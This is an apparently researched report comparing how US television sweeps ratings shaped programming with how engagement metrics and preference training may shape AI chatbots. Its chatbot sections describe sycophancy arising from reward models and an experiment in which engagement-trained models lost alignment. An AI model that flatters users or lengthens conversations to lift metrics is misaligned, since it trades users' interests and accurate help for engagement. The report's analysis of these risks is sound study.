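# Television sweeps and engagement-optimised chatbots: how measuring an audience changes what it is given

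## Television ratings and chatbot engagement: the background

For decades, most local television stations in the United States learned the size of their audiences from surveys called sweeps, which ran in only four months of the year: November, February, May and July. Stations and networks knew the dates in advance and saved weddings, guest stars and frightening news reports for those weeks. Companies that make AI chatbots such as ChatGPT also measure their audiences, but they do so continuously, and they can use the results to decide how a chatbot should behave. Both businesses measure an audience and may change what they give it as a result. How well television serves as a guide to chatbots depends on how each business works, beginning with who pays.

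### Networks, stations and affiliates

American commercial television consists of national networks and local stations. A network, such as ABC, CBS, NBC or Fox, puts together a national schedule of programmes. A station broadcasts in one local market, usually a city and the surrounding area. Networks own some stations, but they reach most of the country through affiliates, which are independently owned stations that carry a network's programmes alongside their own, especially local news. The audience-measurement company Nielsen divides the country into 210 of these markets. According to a Slate explainer from about 2004, the largest market, New York, had more than 7 million television households, while North Platte, Nebraska, had 15,670.

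A viewer with an aerial pays nothing to watch. Advertisers pay for the chance to reach the people watching. A standard half-hour holds about 22 minutes of programme and eight minutes of commercials, according to Roos, in *How Sweeps Week Works*. The network sells six of those eight minutes to national advertisers, and the affiliate sells the other two locally. A car manufacturer can therefore buy time from the network to reach the whole country, while a car dealer in Topeka can buy time from the local station. Both the network and the station need a measure of their audience to set their prices.

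*Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) gives five reasons why a ratings industry grew up around radio and then television. The first is that broadcasting left no purchase record like a newspaper's sales or a cinema's box office. Listeners could also switch stations at any moment for free. Early radio advertisers often produced the programmes themselves and wanted to know how their own show had done. The range of a radio signal shifted with the hour and the weather, so nobody could work out the size of an audience from a map. And because people had to listen at the time of the broadcast, a survey could reach them fairly cheaply. The first regular ratings survey, in 1930, used telephone interviews in which people recalled what they had heard at home.

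By the 1980s, according to Beville, ratings determined the price of commercials, the pay of performers, the resale value of stations and whether executives kept their jobs. Beville had spent decades at NBC and had helped several ratings firms get started, but the same preface calls ratings "rough estimates by crude tools". Complaints about the industry's dependence on ratings are nearly as old as television. History Matters, a teaching site, reprints a 1954 *Collier's* article in which Bill Davidson attacked all four rating methods then in use.

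### Rating and share

The two main measures of a television audience are rating and share. A programme's *rating* is the percentage of all television households that are watching it, and its *share* is the percentage of sets in use that are tuned to it. Suppose a town has 100 homes with one set each. At eight in the evening, 60 sets are on, and 12 of them show a particular comedy. The comedy has a rating of 12 (12 out of 100) and a share of 20 (12 out of 60).

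Rating and share can move in opposite directions. Suppose the station shifts the comedy to midnight, when only 20 sets are on, and eight of those are tuned to it. The rating falls by a third, to 8, while the share doubles to 40. Advertisers who want to reach people will look first at the rating, while programmers will use the share to compare the show with its rivals at that hour. Ratings companies also report both figures for demographic groups, and Roos notes that advertisers particularly favour adults aged 18 to 49.

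The ratings company picks a sample of homes and projects from it, and the samples were once very small. Beville describes a survey of Washington in May 1949 by the American Research Bureau (ARB), later Nielsen's main rival under the name Arbitron. ARB placed 455 diaries, paper booklets for recording a household's viewing over a week, and got 364 usable ones back. Milton Berle's show had a rating of 65, or about 237 of the 364 diaries.

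Samples have since grown much larger. *Who's Really Watching?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) reports that Nielsen now combines viewing data from more than 45 million households with a panel of more than 100,000 people. The company still needs the panel because a set can be on when nobody is watching. Smriti Sharma of Comscore, a competing measurement firm, gave Slater-Robins the example of a smart television that plays for three hours. The data show exactly what was on, but not necessarily whether the audience was one young adult, a family of four, or someone cooking in the next room who had left the set running. The added household data give a more detailed count of what sets play but still don't reliably measure who is watching, and chatbot makers face the same difficulty.

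### The sweeps and their name

Nielsen measured national audiences all year, but it measured local ones mainly through handwritten diaries, which were too expensive to process continuously. It therefore surveyed every local market in four four-week periods a year, and local stations based their advertising prices on the results. HispanicAd's *'The Sweeps'* (2004) adds that Nielsen used diaries in up to three further months in some larger markets. According to the entry *sweeps* (2022) on the etymology site Wordorigins, Nielsen replaced this system with twelve monthly surveys a year in 2018.

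Sources disagree about where the name "sweeps" comes from. The usual explanation is that Nielsen mailed out its first television diaries in 1954 and collected them region by region, starting in the East and sweeping west. Time (2009), Roos and Slate all give this account. HispanicAd says instead that the sweep was in the order of processing, from the Northeast to the South, the Midwest and finally the West. Wordorigins found no evidence for the east-to-west story and suspects it was invented later to explain the word. It favours the simpler explanation that the name refers to sweeping up data. Its earliest examples from the general press are much later than 1954. A *Houston Chronicle* column of October 1967 mentions Nielsen's "big November sweeps", and another from the same paper dates from February 1968.

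The trade record gives a further reason for doubt. In February 1954 the trade magazine *Sponsor* reported that Nielsen would start local ratings late that summer or early that autumn if enough agencies and stations bought them. It said five other firms were already in the field and called the competition a race (Sponsor, 1954). According to Beville, the Nielsen service started with six markets, too few for much of a sweep across a continent, and reached 30 by the autumn of 1955.

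ARB may have been the first to survey the whole country. An advertisement in Sponsor (1959) promised buyers separate audience figures for each of the country's 500-plus stations, "for the first time in history". Beville dates ARB's "simultaneous sweeps" to that year and defines a national sweep as measuring all markets at once. He was writing in the 1980s and may have applied a later word to an earlier practice. But if the trade did use the word that way around 1960, it referred to the survey's completeness, not its direction. Nielsen could still have processed its diaries from east to west, as HispanicAd describes, but the name would not have come from that practice.

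### How makers train a chatbot, and what they can count

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it is a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. The developer then trains it further on examples of good replies.

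The next stage is training on human preferences. People read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. From many thousands of these choices, the maker trains a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which reply people will prefer. It does this by giving each reply a score. In the standard version, if two replies score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The chatbot then produces large numbers of replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Makers also train chatbots on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answers without human judgement.

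Raters choose the reply that looks better to them, often after a short reading. If they tend to like agreement or praise, the reward model will score both highly, and the chatbot will produce more of them. This is one source of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Nothing in the procedure so far requires anyone to measure how much people use the chatbot. *Engagement metrics*, the numbers that record use, come from the maker's own logs. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot for the first time one Monday. They hold 1,500 conversations and send 9,000 messages, and 400 of them open it again the following Monday. The maker can read off:

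- 1,000 daily users
- nine messages per user
- a conversation length of six messages
- a seven-day *retention* (the share of users who come back after a given time) of 40%

It can also run an *A/B test*, giving two versions of the chatbot to random groups of users and comparing these figures between the groups.

Beville traced the ratings business to broadcasters' lack of a purchase record. Chatbot makers have such a record because every message passes through their computers, and it is much richer than anything a station had. They can classify what people ask for as well as count how often they ask. OpenAI has published such figures for ChatGPT. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and that requests for advice overtook requests for writing.

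The logs contain no direct sign of whether a reply helped. A user may send a sixth message because they have become interested in the subject, or because the replies to the first five didn't help. A long conversation can therefore mislead in the same way as Sharma's abandoned television. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* also points out that longer conversations give a company more training data and better retention figures, even where a short answer would have served the user better.

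In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan trace the problem to online platforms' assumption that what users do shows what they want. Many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. On this view, a company could sincerely try to please its users and still fail, because its evidence about what pleases them is faulty. The paper is about online platforms in general, and its argument applies to chatbots to the extent that their makers rely on behaviour in the same way, which is an empirical question.

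### Goodhart's law and the two claims

The general principle behind these worries is *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on auditing British universities, as quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* gives an academic example. If a university promotes researchers for the number of papers they publish, some of them will split one paper into three, which raises the count without improving the research.

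Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", describes a tendency, not a rule that always holds. A station can raise its rating by making a better programme, and a chatbot maker can raise retention by improving the chatbot's answers. The strength of the tendency depends on how easily people can change the number without improving what it is supposed to measure.

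The extra viewers in a sweeps month were real, but their number was no longer a sound basis for forecasting audiences in the other eight months. Slate called sweeps weeks "almost perfectly unrepresentative" of the year. The messages people send a chatbot are also real, but it is doubtful that more messages mean better help. Bad ratings forecasts mostly harm advertisers, whereas unhelpful chatbot messages harm the user.

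That leaves two claims to test. The first is that measuring audiences changed what American television broadcast, in ways predictable from the survey dates and how advertising was priced. The second is that engagement metrics change chatbots similarly, so that their replies drift towards whatever raises those metrics.

The television claim is easier to check, because the same station, with the same staff, can be compared in measured and unmeasured months. Chatbot makers have no unmeasured months, so the evidence has to come from experiments, company records and differences between versions. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a newsletter item, summarises one such experiment, known as "Moloch's Bargain", which found that fine-tuning language models to win engagement, purchases or votes affected their alignment with social values. Those models were writing material to compete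 for an audience, such as social media posts, so their position was closer to a station's than to that of a chatbot in a private conversation with one user.

Other writers have compared chatbots with older media funded by advertising. The comparison closest to this report's is in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, a June 2026 newspaper commentary by Brady and Finkel. They argue that when advertisers pay for a free product, the company makes its money by capturing attention, and that this was true of broadcast television and social media and will be true of AI. In their view, this matters even if advertisers never influence a reply, as long as the company keeps whatever design choices bring people back. To the objection that a chatbot is a tool and a social network is not, they answer that the business model matters more than the technology.

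That answer is weaker for chatbots funded by subscriptions, although a subscriber who stops using the product may also stop paying. Their piece discusses television in only one sentence, and the rest of its history is about social media. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of chatbots with the sweeps. This report makes that comparison, but anything it suggests about chatbots is an inference by analogy until evidence from chatbots supports it.

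## How four months of viewing set a year's advertising prices

Stations sold commercials all year at prices that depended on the four sweeps. An extra viewer during the November sweep could raise those prices for months, while one in December, when there was no sweep, could not directly affect them. How strongly this encouraged stations to chase viewers during sweeps depends on how the viewing recorded in household diaries affected advertising revenue.

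### From an address to a diary

About 150 markets still relied on diaries in 2016, when Williams, a Nielsen researcher, described the procedure in a talk, *Moving from a Household-Level Set-Based Diary to a Personal Level Multi-Source TV*. Nielsen drew a sample of home addresses and tried to match each one to a telephone number. If it found a number, it called to ask permission and then posted the diaries. Otherwise, it first posted a short questionnaire asking for a number.

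A household received one diary for each television set, up to five. Each diary covered a week, or eight days in homes with a digital recorder, and was divided into 15-minute rows. The household wrote down what was on that set and who was watching, including guests and children as young as two.

According to the encyclopaedia entry *Nielsen Media Research*, Nielsen used a new panel of households in each week of a sweeps period, so no home reported on the whole month. TVWeek reports that if too few diaries came back from the early mailings, Nielsen could send more in the last two rounds.

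The completed diaries went to a processing centre in Dunedin, Florida. In *Meet the Nielsens*, Jensen (1999) describes one viewer who recorded watching "the news with the nice-looking anchor with glasses" and others who named a station and then an anchor who worked for its rival. Part-time workers, many of them retired, had to decide what each household had really seen.

A channel got credit for a whole 15-minute block if someone watched it for at least five minutes of that block, and no credit otherwise. A person who watched three channels for five minutes each within one block therefore counted as a viewer of all three for the full 15 minutes.

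Many homes dropped out before this stage. Arbitron's 1977 guide for subscribers gives figures for a specimen market with invented county names. Of the 1,712 television households the company picked, 1,257 accepted diaries and 691 (40%) returned usable ones. Cooperation later got worse. In May 1998, according to Jensen, only 31.7% of the people Nielsen contacted agreed to keep a diary. Nielsen tested a redesigned diary in late 2015, and Williams reports a response rate of about 16% among homes with a known telephone number that received the television diary first. The companies and methods differ, so these figures are better evidence that cooperation fell than of how far it fell.

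### The book

The ratings company then published a report on each market, which the trade called the *book*. Arbitron's specimen report has ratings and shares for each station in 18 parts of the day, ratings for individual programmes, and separate figures for groups such as women aged 18 to 49. A household rating was a percentage of the market's television households, so in a market with 435,200 of them, a rating of 6 meant about 26,100 homes. The book also listed local supermarket chains, drugstores and car registrations, which Arbitron recommended to stations as a guide to possible advertisers.

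Many of the ratings were four-week averages, so a single unusual night could affect advertising prices for months. Suppose a station normally has a rating of 8 on Thursdays at ten, and a special programme doubles that to 16 in one of the four weeks. The average for the hour is then 10, and the station can quote that rating when it sells advertising on ordinary Thursdays for the next few months. In some markets the book also gave ratings week by week, so a careful buyer could spot the special. But each weekly figure was much less reliable than the average because it came from only about a quarter of the diaries.

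### From the book to the price

Buyers compared stations by their *cost per rating point*, the price of a commercial divided by the rating of the programme around it. A $500 commercial in a newscast with a rating of 10 costs $50 a point. If the newscast's rating rises to 11 in the next ratings book and the price per point stays the same, the station can ask for $550.

Buyers added up the ratings of all the commercials in a campaign to get *gross rating points*. Twenty commercials with a rating of 10 each make 200 points. Arbitron warned its subscribers that 100 points did not mean an advertisement had reached everyone in the market, because the total includes the same home each time it sees the advertisement.

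A price usually lasted until the next ratings book, three months later according to Slate. Next TV's *Sweeps Mentality Still Part of Stations DNA* says the May figures lasted twice as long as the others. Many in the business discounted the July survey because viewers were on holiday and the networks mostly showed repeats, so four weeks in May could influence prices until the November results came out.

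Surowiecki estimated in *The Way We Watch*, a February 2003 New Yorker column, that the sweeps steered more than $20 billion of advertising a year. A station couldn't escape the sweeps by cancelling its ratings subscription, because advertising agencies and large buyers had the figures anyway and used them to make their decisions, as Northpine's *Newsroom Notes Sweeps Week Sweeps Month TV Ratings Basics Explained* (2022) points out.

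Ratings were only one influence on price. BIA/Kelsey's *Sizing the Opportunity for Measuring & Monetizing Local TV Audiences* (2017) names two others: how much advertisers value a particular programme's audience, and negotiation. It divided the 2016 revenue of six Los Angeles stations by the rating points each had collected over the year. KTTV earned $23,690 a point and KTLA $7,119, so the same measured audience brought KTTV more than three times as much revenue.

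Some advertisers cared little about ratings. In *The Biz*, Ulrich describes salespeople who dealt directly with local business owners instead of agencies. The owners wanted to know whether a commercial worked and were no longer impressed that a station's news was number one.

### What one point was worth

A made-up example shows the scale. A newscast charges $50 per rating point for each commercial and carries 12 commercials a night, five nights a week. Over a 13-week quarter, one extra point brings in

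$50 × 12 × 5 × 13 = $39,000.

If the point comes from a May book that stays in use for 26 weeks, it brings in $78,000.

The closest real figures are BIA/Kelsey's averages for whole markets in 2016. A rating point brought in $12,787 in Los Angeles, $1,124 in Kansas City and $496 in Madison, Wisconsin. (The report's text gives $12.8 million for Los Angeles, but its table lists revenue in thousands of dollars, which works out to $12,787 per point.) The imaginary newscast earns $600 per point for each broadcast, between the Madison and Kansas City figures. The comparison is rough because BIA/Kelsey doesn't state what length of viewing its points cover.

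For an average station, $39,000 a quarter was a meaningful sum. *Television*, a chapter of a report by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, puts the average station's 2009 revenue at $13.5 million and its pre-tax profit at $1.1 million. That was a bad year, and the profit was down from $4.2 million in 2006. The extra point would add $156,000 over a full year, about 14% of the 2009 profit. Much of that would be profit, because a commercial costs no more to broadcast when more people watch it, although the station may have spent money to attract them.

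News was the obvious place for stations to seek the extra ratings point. Stations that produced news got 44.7% of their 2009 revenue from it, although it filled an average of four hours and 36 minutes of each weekday. They also kept all the advertising money from their newscasts, but not all of it from network programmes.

### How much of a rating was chance

A rating from a sample of diaries has a margin of error. If a proportion *p* of homes watch a programme and the company has *n* usable diaries, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 400 diaries and a rating of 10, that is

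√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 rating points.

About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rating, or about 3 points either way. A newscast with a published rating of 10 could easily have a true rating of 8 or 12.

Comparing two stations is harder still, because both estimates contain error. If one newscast gets a 10 and its rival a 9, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, more than twice the gap. Two newscasts with equal audiences would get ratings a point or more apart in about two surveys out of three. A station that advertised itself as number one after a one-point win may have been lucky. At the prices in the example, a three-point error was worth $117,000 a quarter, to the station if the rating was too high or to its advertisers if it was too low.

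The formula simplifies what the companies did. Averaging a newscast's rating over five nights reduces the error, but much less than five separate samples would, because the same homes supply the data for all five nights. Weighting the diaries to match the population usually increases the error.

The error also grows quickly for the narrow age groups that advertisers wanted. Williams reports that Nielsen's regular diary sample in Charlottesville, Virginia, contained 69 adults aged 18 to 49 in one week of November 2015. A rating of 10 from 69 people has a standard error of 3.6 points. ARB (1974) acknowledged that it had only rough measures of the error for small groups, and Arbitron's specimen book marks ratings whose standard error is at least a quarter of the rating.

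Buyers and sellers traditionally accepted an error of up to 10% of the rating. The newscast in the example exceeds that limit, with an error of 1.5 points on a rating of 10, or 15%. For a programme with a rating of 2, the same 400 diaries give an error of about 35%. The Council for Research Excellence (2013), an industry group that Nielsen funded, examined 31 diary markets using May surveys going back to 2001. Ratings for late newscasts met the 10% standard only 20.7% of the time, and those for early-evening newscasts met it 18.1% of the time.

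More diaries would have reduced sampling error, but not the bias from who kept them. Poynter (2013) describes a $2.1 million study in Dallas, Albuquerque and Paducah that compared people who filled in diaries with those who didn't. Diary keepers were more often white, over 50 and without children at home. They also watched more television, and more of CBS and NBC. The entries were also unreliable. *Adjusting Diary Ratings for Misreporting* (1987) compared diaries with electronic meters in the same markets and found that diary homes generally reported too little viewing, though they reported too much at some times and for some stations.

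Stations still had good reason to chase viewers during a sweep. However noisy the survey, a real gain of one point raised the expected rating in the book by about one point, and the station sold advertising on that rating. A good special might go unrewarded, and a rival might win by luck, but over several years of surveys a station that reliably attracted more viewers in the measured weeks would come out ahead.

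### Why the surveys stayed periodic

Measuring only four months a year limited the cost of collecting viewing diaries. Someone had to post, decipher and enter each one, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many. In May 1998, The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Sweeps Months Worth the Fuss?* described proposals to extend diary-keeping from 16 weeks a year to 32 or 48, or to measure continuously with more equipment in homes. Many broadcasters liked continuous measurement, but local stations would have paid most of the cost.

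Set meters record the channel but not who is watching. Nielsen charged three times as much for them as for diaries, and Jensen reports that many stations refused to buy the meters. The Week's *TV's phony ratings game*, from the early 2000s, reports that stations in 155 markets could not afford electronic measurement. Surowiecki calls this a collective action problem. Almost everyone in the business would have been better off without sweeps, but no single company stood to gain enough to pay for the alternative.

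Established affiliates also had a reason to keep the diaries. Someone who fills in a diary several days late is more likely to remember a famous programme than twenty minutes on an obscure cable channel. David Poltrack, head of research at CBS, told Surowiecki that diaries probably gave affiliates higher ratings than another system would. Ratings now come out every month, but agencies still give the old sweeps months extra weight, according to the station manager Hank Price.

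### Why the networks helped

The national networks didn't need the sweeps to set their prices, because they had ratings all year. By the late 1990s these came from people meters in 5,000 homes, which recorded what was watched and who was watching. The networks also had far more money at stake than a station did. According to MediaPost's *Prime Time Rating Points Valued at Nearly 400 Mil*, one household rating point across a year of prime time was worth $389.4 million to ABC, CBS and NBC in 2004–05. Selling on year-round ratings gave a network good reason to spread its best programmes over the year.

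Networks moved their strongest programmes into the sweeps to help the stations that carried them. They owned stations in the largest cities, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nielsen Meters Will Alter Local TV Ratings* put local television advertising in the top ten markets at more than $8 billion a year in 2003. Elsewhere the networks relied on affiliates, which could cause problems for them.

In the autumn of 2009, NBC gave Jay Leno a talk show at ten o'clock five nights a week, just before the late local news. The show averaged 5.1 million viewers. Affiliates complained publicly that it delivered too small an audience to their newscasts, and NBC took it off the air in February 2010. Next TV's *Broadcast Networks Not Giving Affiliates' Late Local News Telecasts Much Lead-In Help* cites estimates that the late news brought in as much as a third of a station's advertising revenue.

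The more films and specials the networks put into sweeps months to help their stations, the less money they had for programmes during the rest of the year. Poltrack called sweeps "just an unwelcome phenomenon we have to deal with every three months". Cable networks also sold national advertising on ratings collected all year, but they had no affiliates to support. Dave Zornow, writing about local advertising sales, says they rarely concerned themselves with sweeps. Cable networks differed from broadcasters in other ways, but this is what we would expect if the local surveys, rather than a general seasonal habit, caused the broadcasters' behaviour.

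### Lead-ins and the rest of the scheduler's tools

A network could raise a local newscast's rating by airing a popular programme before it, because some viewers stay on a channel after a programme ends. Schedulers call the earlier programme the *lead-in*. They also placed new or weak comedies between two popular ones, to pick up viewers from the first and keep those waiting for the second. In *counter-programming*, a channel offers something for the people its rivals are neglecting, such as a romantic film against a football match. Schedulers used these methods throughout the year, but local stations benefited most during sweeps.

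Research supports the schedulers' belief in lead-ins. *Correlating lead-in show ratings with local television news ratings*, a study of three affiliates in one large market over two years, found moderate to high correlations between the ratings of the late news and the programme before it. But it is hard to separate the effect of a lead-in from viewers' liking for a channel, because a station with a loyal audience would have high ratings for both programmes even if nobody stayed on out of habit.

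Esteves-Sorenson and Perretti (2012), in *Micro-costs*, dealt with this problem by looking at who was watching in Italy, where viewers had six channels and almost everyone had a remote control. More men watched the news when it followed a football match, and more women watched the same channel's news when it followed a programme that appealed to women. Loyalty to the channel can't easily explain an audience that changes with the previous programme. According to ScienceBlog's *Television Viewers Procrastinate While Changing Channels*, a programme's audience rose by 2% to 4% for each 10% rise in the audience of the one before. The researchers estimated that the channels' profits would fall by 20% to 40% if they stopped considering this effect when scheduling programmes.

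The best explanation they found was that viewers procrastinate over changing the channel, even though it takes one press of a button. Earlier American research had mainly credited the advertisements networks run during one programme for the next, but Italian channels rarely used these.

If the Italian result held for an American station, a network special that drew 50% more viewers than the usual ten o'clock show would raise the audience of the following news by roughly 10% to 20%, or one to two points for a newscast with a rating of 10. The network would have to draw that many extra viewers on most nights of the sweep to raise the four-week average by the same amount. At the prices in the earlier example, the station would then earn another $39,000 to $78,000 a quarter.

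The carry-over varies a good deal. *Retaining the primetime television audience* (Jardine, Romaniuk and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 1,000 pairs of consecutive programmes in Britain and Australia. Channels kept a larger share of the first programme's audience when the second was also popular, and when both were news. They kept a smaller share when the first programme had a very high rating or when several rivals started a programme at the same time. How a network handles the transition between programmes matters less. *Accelerating the flow*, a study of 240 transitions on the four main American networks, found only a modest effect, which appeared with new autumn schedules but not with familiar spring ones.

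A good newscast could also build its own audience. Pew Research Center's *Audience Retention* (2000) graded local newscasts for quality and compared their audiences with their lead-ins. Across 28 stations, only one with an "A" failed to add viewers, and WXIA in Atlanta beat its lead-in by 33%. Pew concluded that better journalism was the surest way to keep and enlarge an inherited audience. Some of those stations may have had small lead-in audiences, which Jardine and colleagues' results suggest are easier to keep. Even so, a station manager could either improve the news or seek a larger lead-in. Better reporting can take years to change viewers' habits, whereas a network could supply a larger lead-in on any night, including those when households were filling in Nielsen's diaries.

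## What stations and networks broadcast during sweeps

In television, a *stunt* is a special programme, episode or news report scheduled to raise the audience during a measured period. The listings for the sweeps months of November, February, May and July are full of stunts, but television also showed weddings and murders in months such as October. To show that the sweeps months were different, researchers have to compare them with months when viewers weren't filling in diaries, and few have tried.

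### Event episodes

The easiest stunt was a big event in a series that people already watched. About 30 million people watched Luke and Laura, the central couple of ABC's daytime serial *General Hospital*, marry over two episodes on 16 and 17 November 1981. The title character of ABC's comedy *Ellen* came out as gay on 30 April 1997, during the May sweeps, which began in late April that year. On NBC's *Friends*, Monica and Chandler married on 17 May 2001.

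A programme shown during a sweep wasn't necessarily scheduled for it. The American television season ends in May, so writers would bring their stories to a climax then even without a sweep. In 1980, an actors' strike delayed the new season by several weeks and probably pushed the answer to a cliffhanger in CBS's *Dallas* into the November sweep. An unseen attacker had shot J.R. Ewing on 21 March, outside any sweep, and the network revealed the culprit on 21 November. The November episode had a rating of 53.3 and a share of 76.

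February is a better month to look at, because the season neither starts nor ends then. CBS broadcast the last episode of *MASH*, its comedy about a Korean War field hospital, on 28 February 1983, after eleven seasons. The network could easily have held the episode until May.

### Films and specials

Networks also scheduled films for the sweeps, some of them about recent crimes. On 23 May 1993 NBC showed *In the Line of Duty: Ambush in Waco*, a drama about a religious sect's armed stand-off with federal agents in Texas. The stand-off had ended in a fire 34 days earlier.

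Yet the best-known contest between true-crime films took place outside the sweeps. Between 28 December 1992 and 3 January 1993, ABC, CBS and NBC each showed a film about Amy Fisher, a Long Island teenager who had shot and wounded a woman in May 1992. Each network apparently cared more about keeping up with the other two than about waiting a month for the February sweeps.

Some sweeps films were serious. ABC scheduled *The Day After*, which depicts a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, for 20 November 1983 and followed it with a studio discussion of nuclear deterrence. About 100 million people saw the film.

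The sweeps could also discourage a network from taking risks in the measured weeks. ABC showed *Roots*, its drama about an enslaved African and his descendants, on eight consecutive nights in January 1977, just before the February sweep. By the usual account, executives feared it would fail and wanted it finished before the measuring started. It became one of the most-watched programmes in American history.

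In the 1990s networks added a cheaper kind of special, made from real footage of accidents and attacks. The UCLA Center for Communication Policy's *1997 television violence report 3* (1997) says that its researchers had identified a new problem the year before, in specials that showed animals attacking and sometimes killing people. The complaint was about television as a whole, so it is evidence of what these specials contained but not of when networks chose to show them.

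### Hidden dangers and investigations on the local news

Local stations mostly added news reports during sweeps. They saved long investigations and warnings about hidden dangers for these periods because they could choose when to show them and advertise them for days beforehand. A report on dishonest garages, for example, can run in any week, while coverage of a fire or an election depends on when the event happens.

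For *Show & Sell*, the Denver weekly Westword taped the late news on four stations every night from 8 to 14 November 1999, in the middle of a sweep. One station used pushpins on a map to show where registered sex offenders lived. Another sent its business reporter to interview a self-confessed online predator, filmed in silhouette. Other stories covered banks that sold customers' personal information and the arguments for and against vaccinating children.

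A station could tie its sweeps stunts to the network's. On 14 November, Denver's CBS station followed the network's earthquake disaster film *Aftershock* with a news report on man-made earthquakes in the city in the 1960s.

Much of the rest was light items on subjects such as Pokémon, holiday bargains and the best vacuum cleaners to buy. Hard local news filled only 19% to 24% of each programme. Newscasts also advertised their own later items, some as many as four times before the report aired.

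Stations also broadcast serious work, such as a two-part investigation of fraudulent telephone cards that ended with Colorado's deputy attorney general promising to look into them. But according to Westword, large investigations had become less common after some notorious abuses. In the worst, a Denver reporter had helped stage the pit-bull fights her report was supposed to expose. Investigations were also expensive, and stations had learned that light features attracted at least as many viewers.

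Investigations appear to have been rare nationally. The Project for Excellence in Journalism, a think tank affiliated with Columbia University, spent five years comparing its grades for local newscasts with their ratings. In 2000 it found only 36 original investigations among nearly 4,000 stories from the most popular news slots, or 0.9%. One of the two weeks it taped was in the February sweep, when stations should have been showing their best work.

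Stations had a reason to pay for investigations they saved for sweeps, because the stories might raise their ratings. But if a reporter found a real danger in September and the station held the story until November, viewers remained exposed to it for two months.

Other journalists reported the difference between measured and unmeasured weeks. As the July 2007 sweep ended in Chicago, WBEZ's *television news choices* (2007) told listeners to expect a temporary end to special programmes, reports and promotions. Some news directors have since said that they spread their best stories over the whole year, according to TVNewsCheck's *Stations No Longer Saving Best For Sweeps*.

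### Measured weeks against ordinary ones

Examples of stunts can't show how much stunts changed the average sweeps month. The most direct test is a master's thesis, *The effects of sweeps* (Abdul, 1989). Abdul picked one sweeps week and one ordinary week at random and taped the last newscast of the evening on five Chicago stations from Monday to Friday. Two people coded the contents and timed each item in seconds, and a third reviewed their work.

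Abdul hypothesised that three things would change significantly between the two periods: the amount of hard news, the amount of soft news, and the stations' ratings positions and audience shares. The abstract reports general support for all three hypotheses but gives no figures or direction of change. The usual complaint about sweeps is that stations show less hard news and more soft news, but the hypothesis about hard news would also have been supported if stations had shown more of it during the sweep.

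Even a clear result would have been weak evidence, because news differs from week to week for reasons unrelated to ratings. The Project for Excellence in Journalism taped two weeks of news in 2002. Terrorism and the war made up 8% of local news stories in the first week, in early March, when American forces were fighting heavily in Afghanistan, and 2% in the second, in late April and early May. A researcher who compared only those two weeks could easily have mistaken this change, which came from the war, for an effect of sweeps.

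Taping more stations in the same city does little to solve this. Abdul had 25 newscasts for each week, but a blizzard or a murder trial in Chicago would have affected all five stations at once. The newscasts were therefore far from independent, and a standard significance test that treats them as independent will produce too many false positives. For a similar reason, the UCLA Center for Communication Policy's *UCLA Television Violence Report* covered every series, film and children's programme on the broadcast networks rather than a sample of one or two weeks, which might have been unusually violent or mild.

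Sixteen years after Abdul, another student still found a gap in the research on whether sensationalism increases during ratings periods. Sinner (2005), in *Sensationalism in local Tv news*, compared ratings and non-ratings periods on four Las Vegas stations: KVBC, KVVU, KLAS and KTNV. The thesis tested eight hypotheses, including that during ratings periods stations would give more time to sensational and human-interest stories, include more sensational elements in other stories, and run sensational stories earlier in the newscast. The abstract doesn't give the results, and the full text is not readily available, so the thesis can't count as evidence for either side.

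The Project for Excellence in Journalism had the material for a much better test. In 2000 it taped 49 stations in 15 cities during one week of the February sweep and one ordinary week in March, and coded 8,095 stories by subject, sources, length and other features. Two years later it taped eight Spanish-language stations during one sweeps week and one ordinary week. But the project combined the sweeps and ordinary weeks in its main findings because its purpose was to grade stations. It is unclear whether it ever published a comparison of the two. A local event would have distorted a comparison across 15 cities much less than one in Chicago alone, but national news could still have distorted it. In 2000, for example, 32 of the stations were in states that held presidential primaries during one of the two weeks.

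### Violent films on Fox and CBS

The best evidence of a change during sweeps concerns films on the national networks and comes from James Hamilton, an economist at Duke University. His *Channeling Violence* (1998) treats violent television as a form of pollution, because broadcasters gain the audience while other people suffer any resulting aggression or crime. Hamilton also studied how the networks changed their programmes in the sweeps months.

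According to a summary of the results in Beale's law review article *The News Media's Influence on Criminal Justice Policy* (2006), Fox showed a higher percentage of violent films during sweeps, and CBS showed a lower one. Fox wanted young viewers, who like violent programmes most and whom many advertisers value because their buying habits aren't yet settled. CBS had an older audience. Beale describes both changes as deliberate but doesn't report their size.

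Hamilton's result suggests that a sweep made each network pursue its own audience harder, which meant more violence on one channel and less on another, whereas critics usually expect sweeps to make television more violent on every network. A study that averaged all the networks together could have missed this effect. If the share of films that were violent rose by ten percentage points on Fox and fell by ten on CBS, and the two showed equal numbers of films, their combined average wouldn't change.

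Hamilton found similar behaviour outside the sweeps. Some channels showed non-violent programmes against Monday night football to attract women, while others showed violent programmes to attract men who wanted more violence than football offered. HBO put violent programmes against the comedy *Seinfeld* on what it called "Testosterone Thursday". Channels thus chose content for particular audiences all year, and the sweeps gave networks a reason to do it more.

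### Why the Parents Television Council's counts can't show a spike

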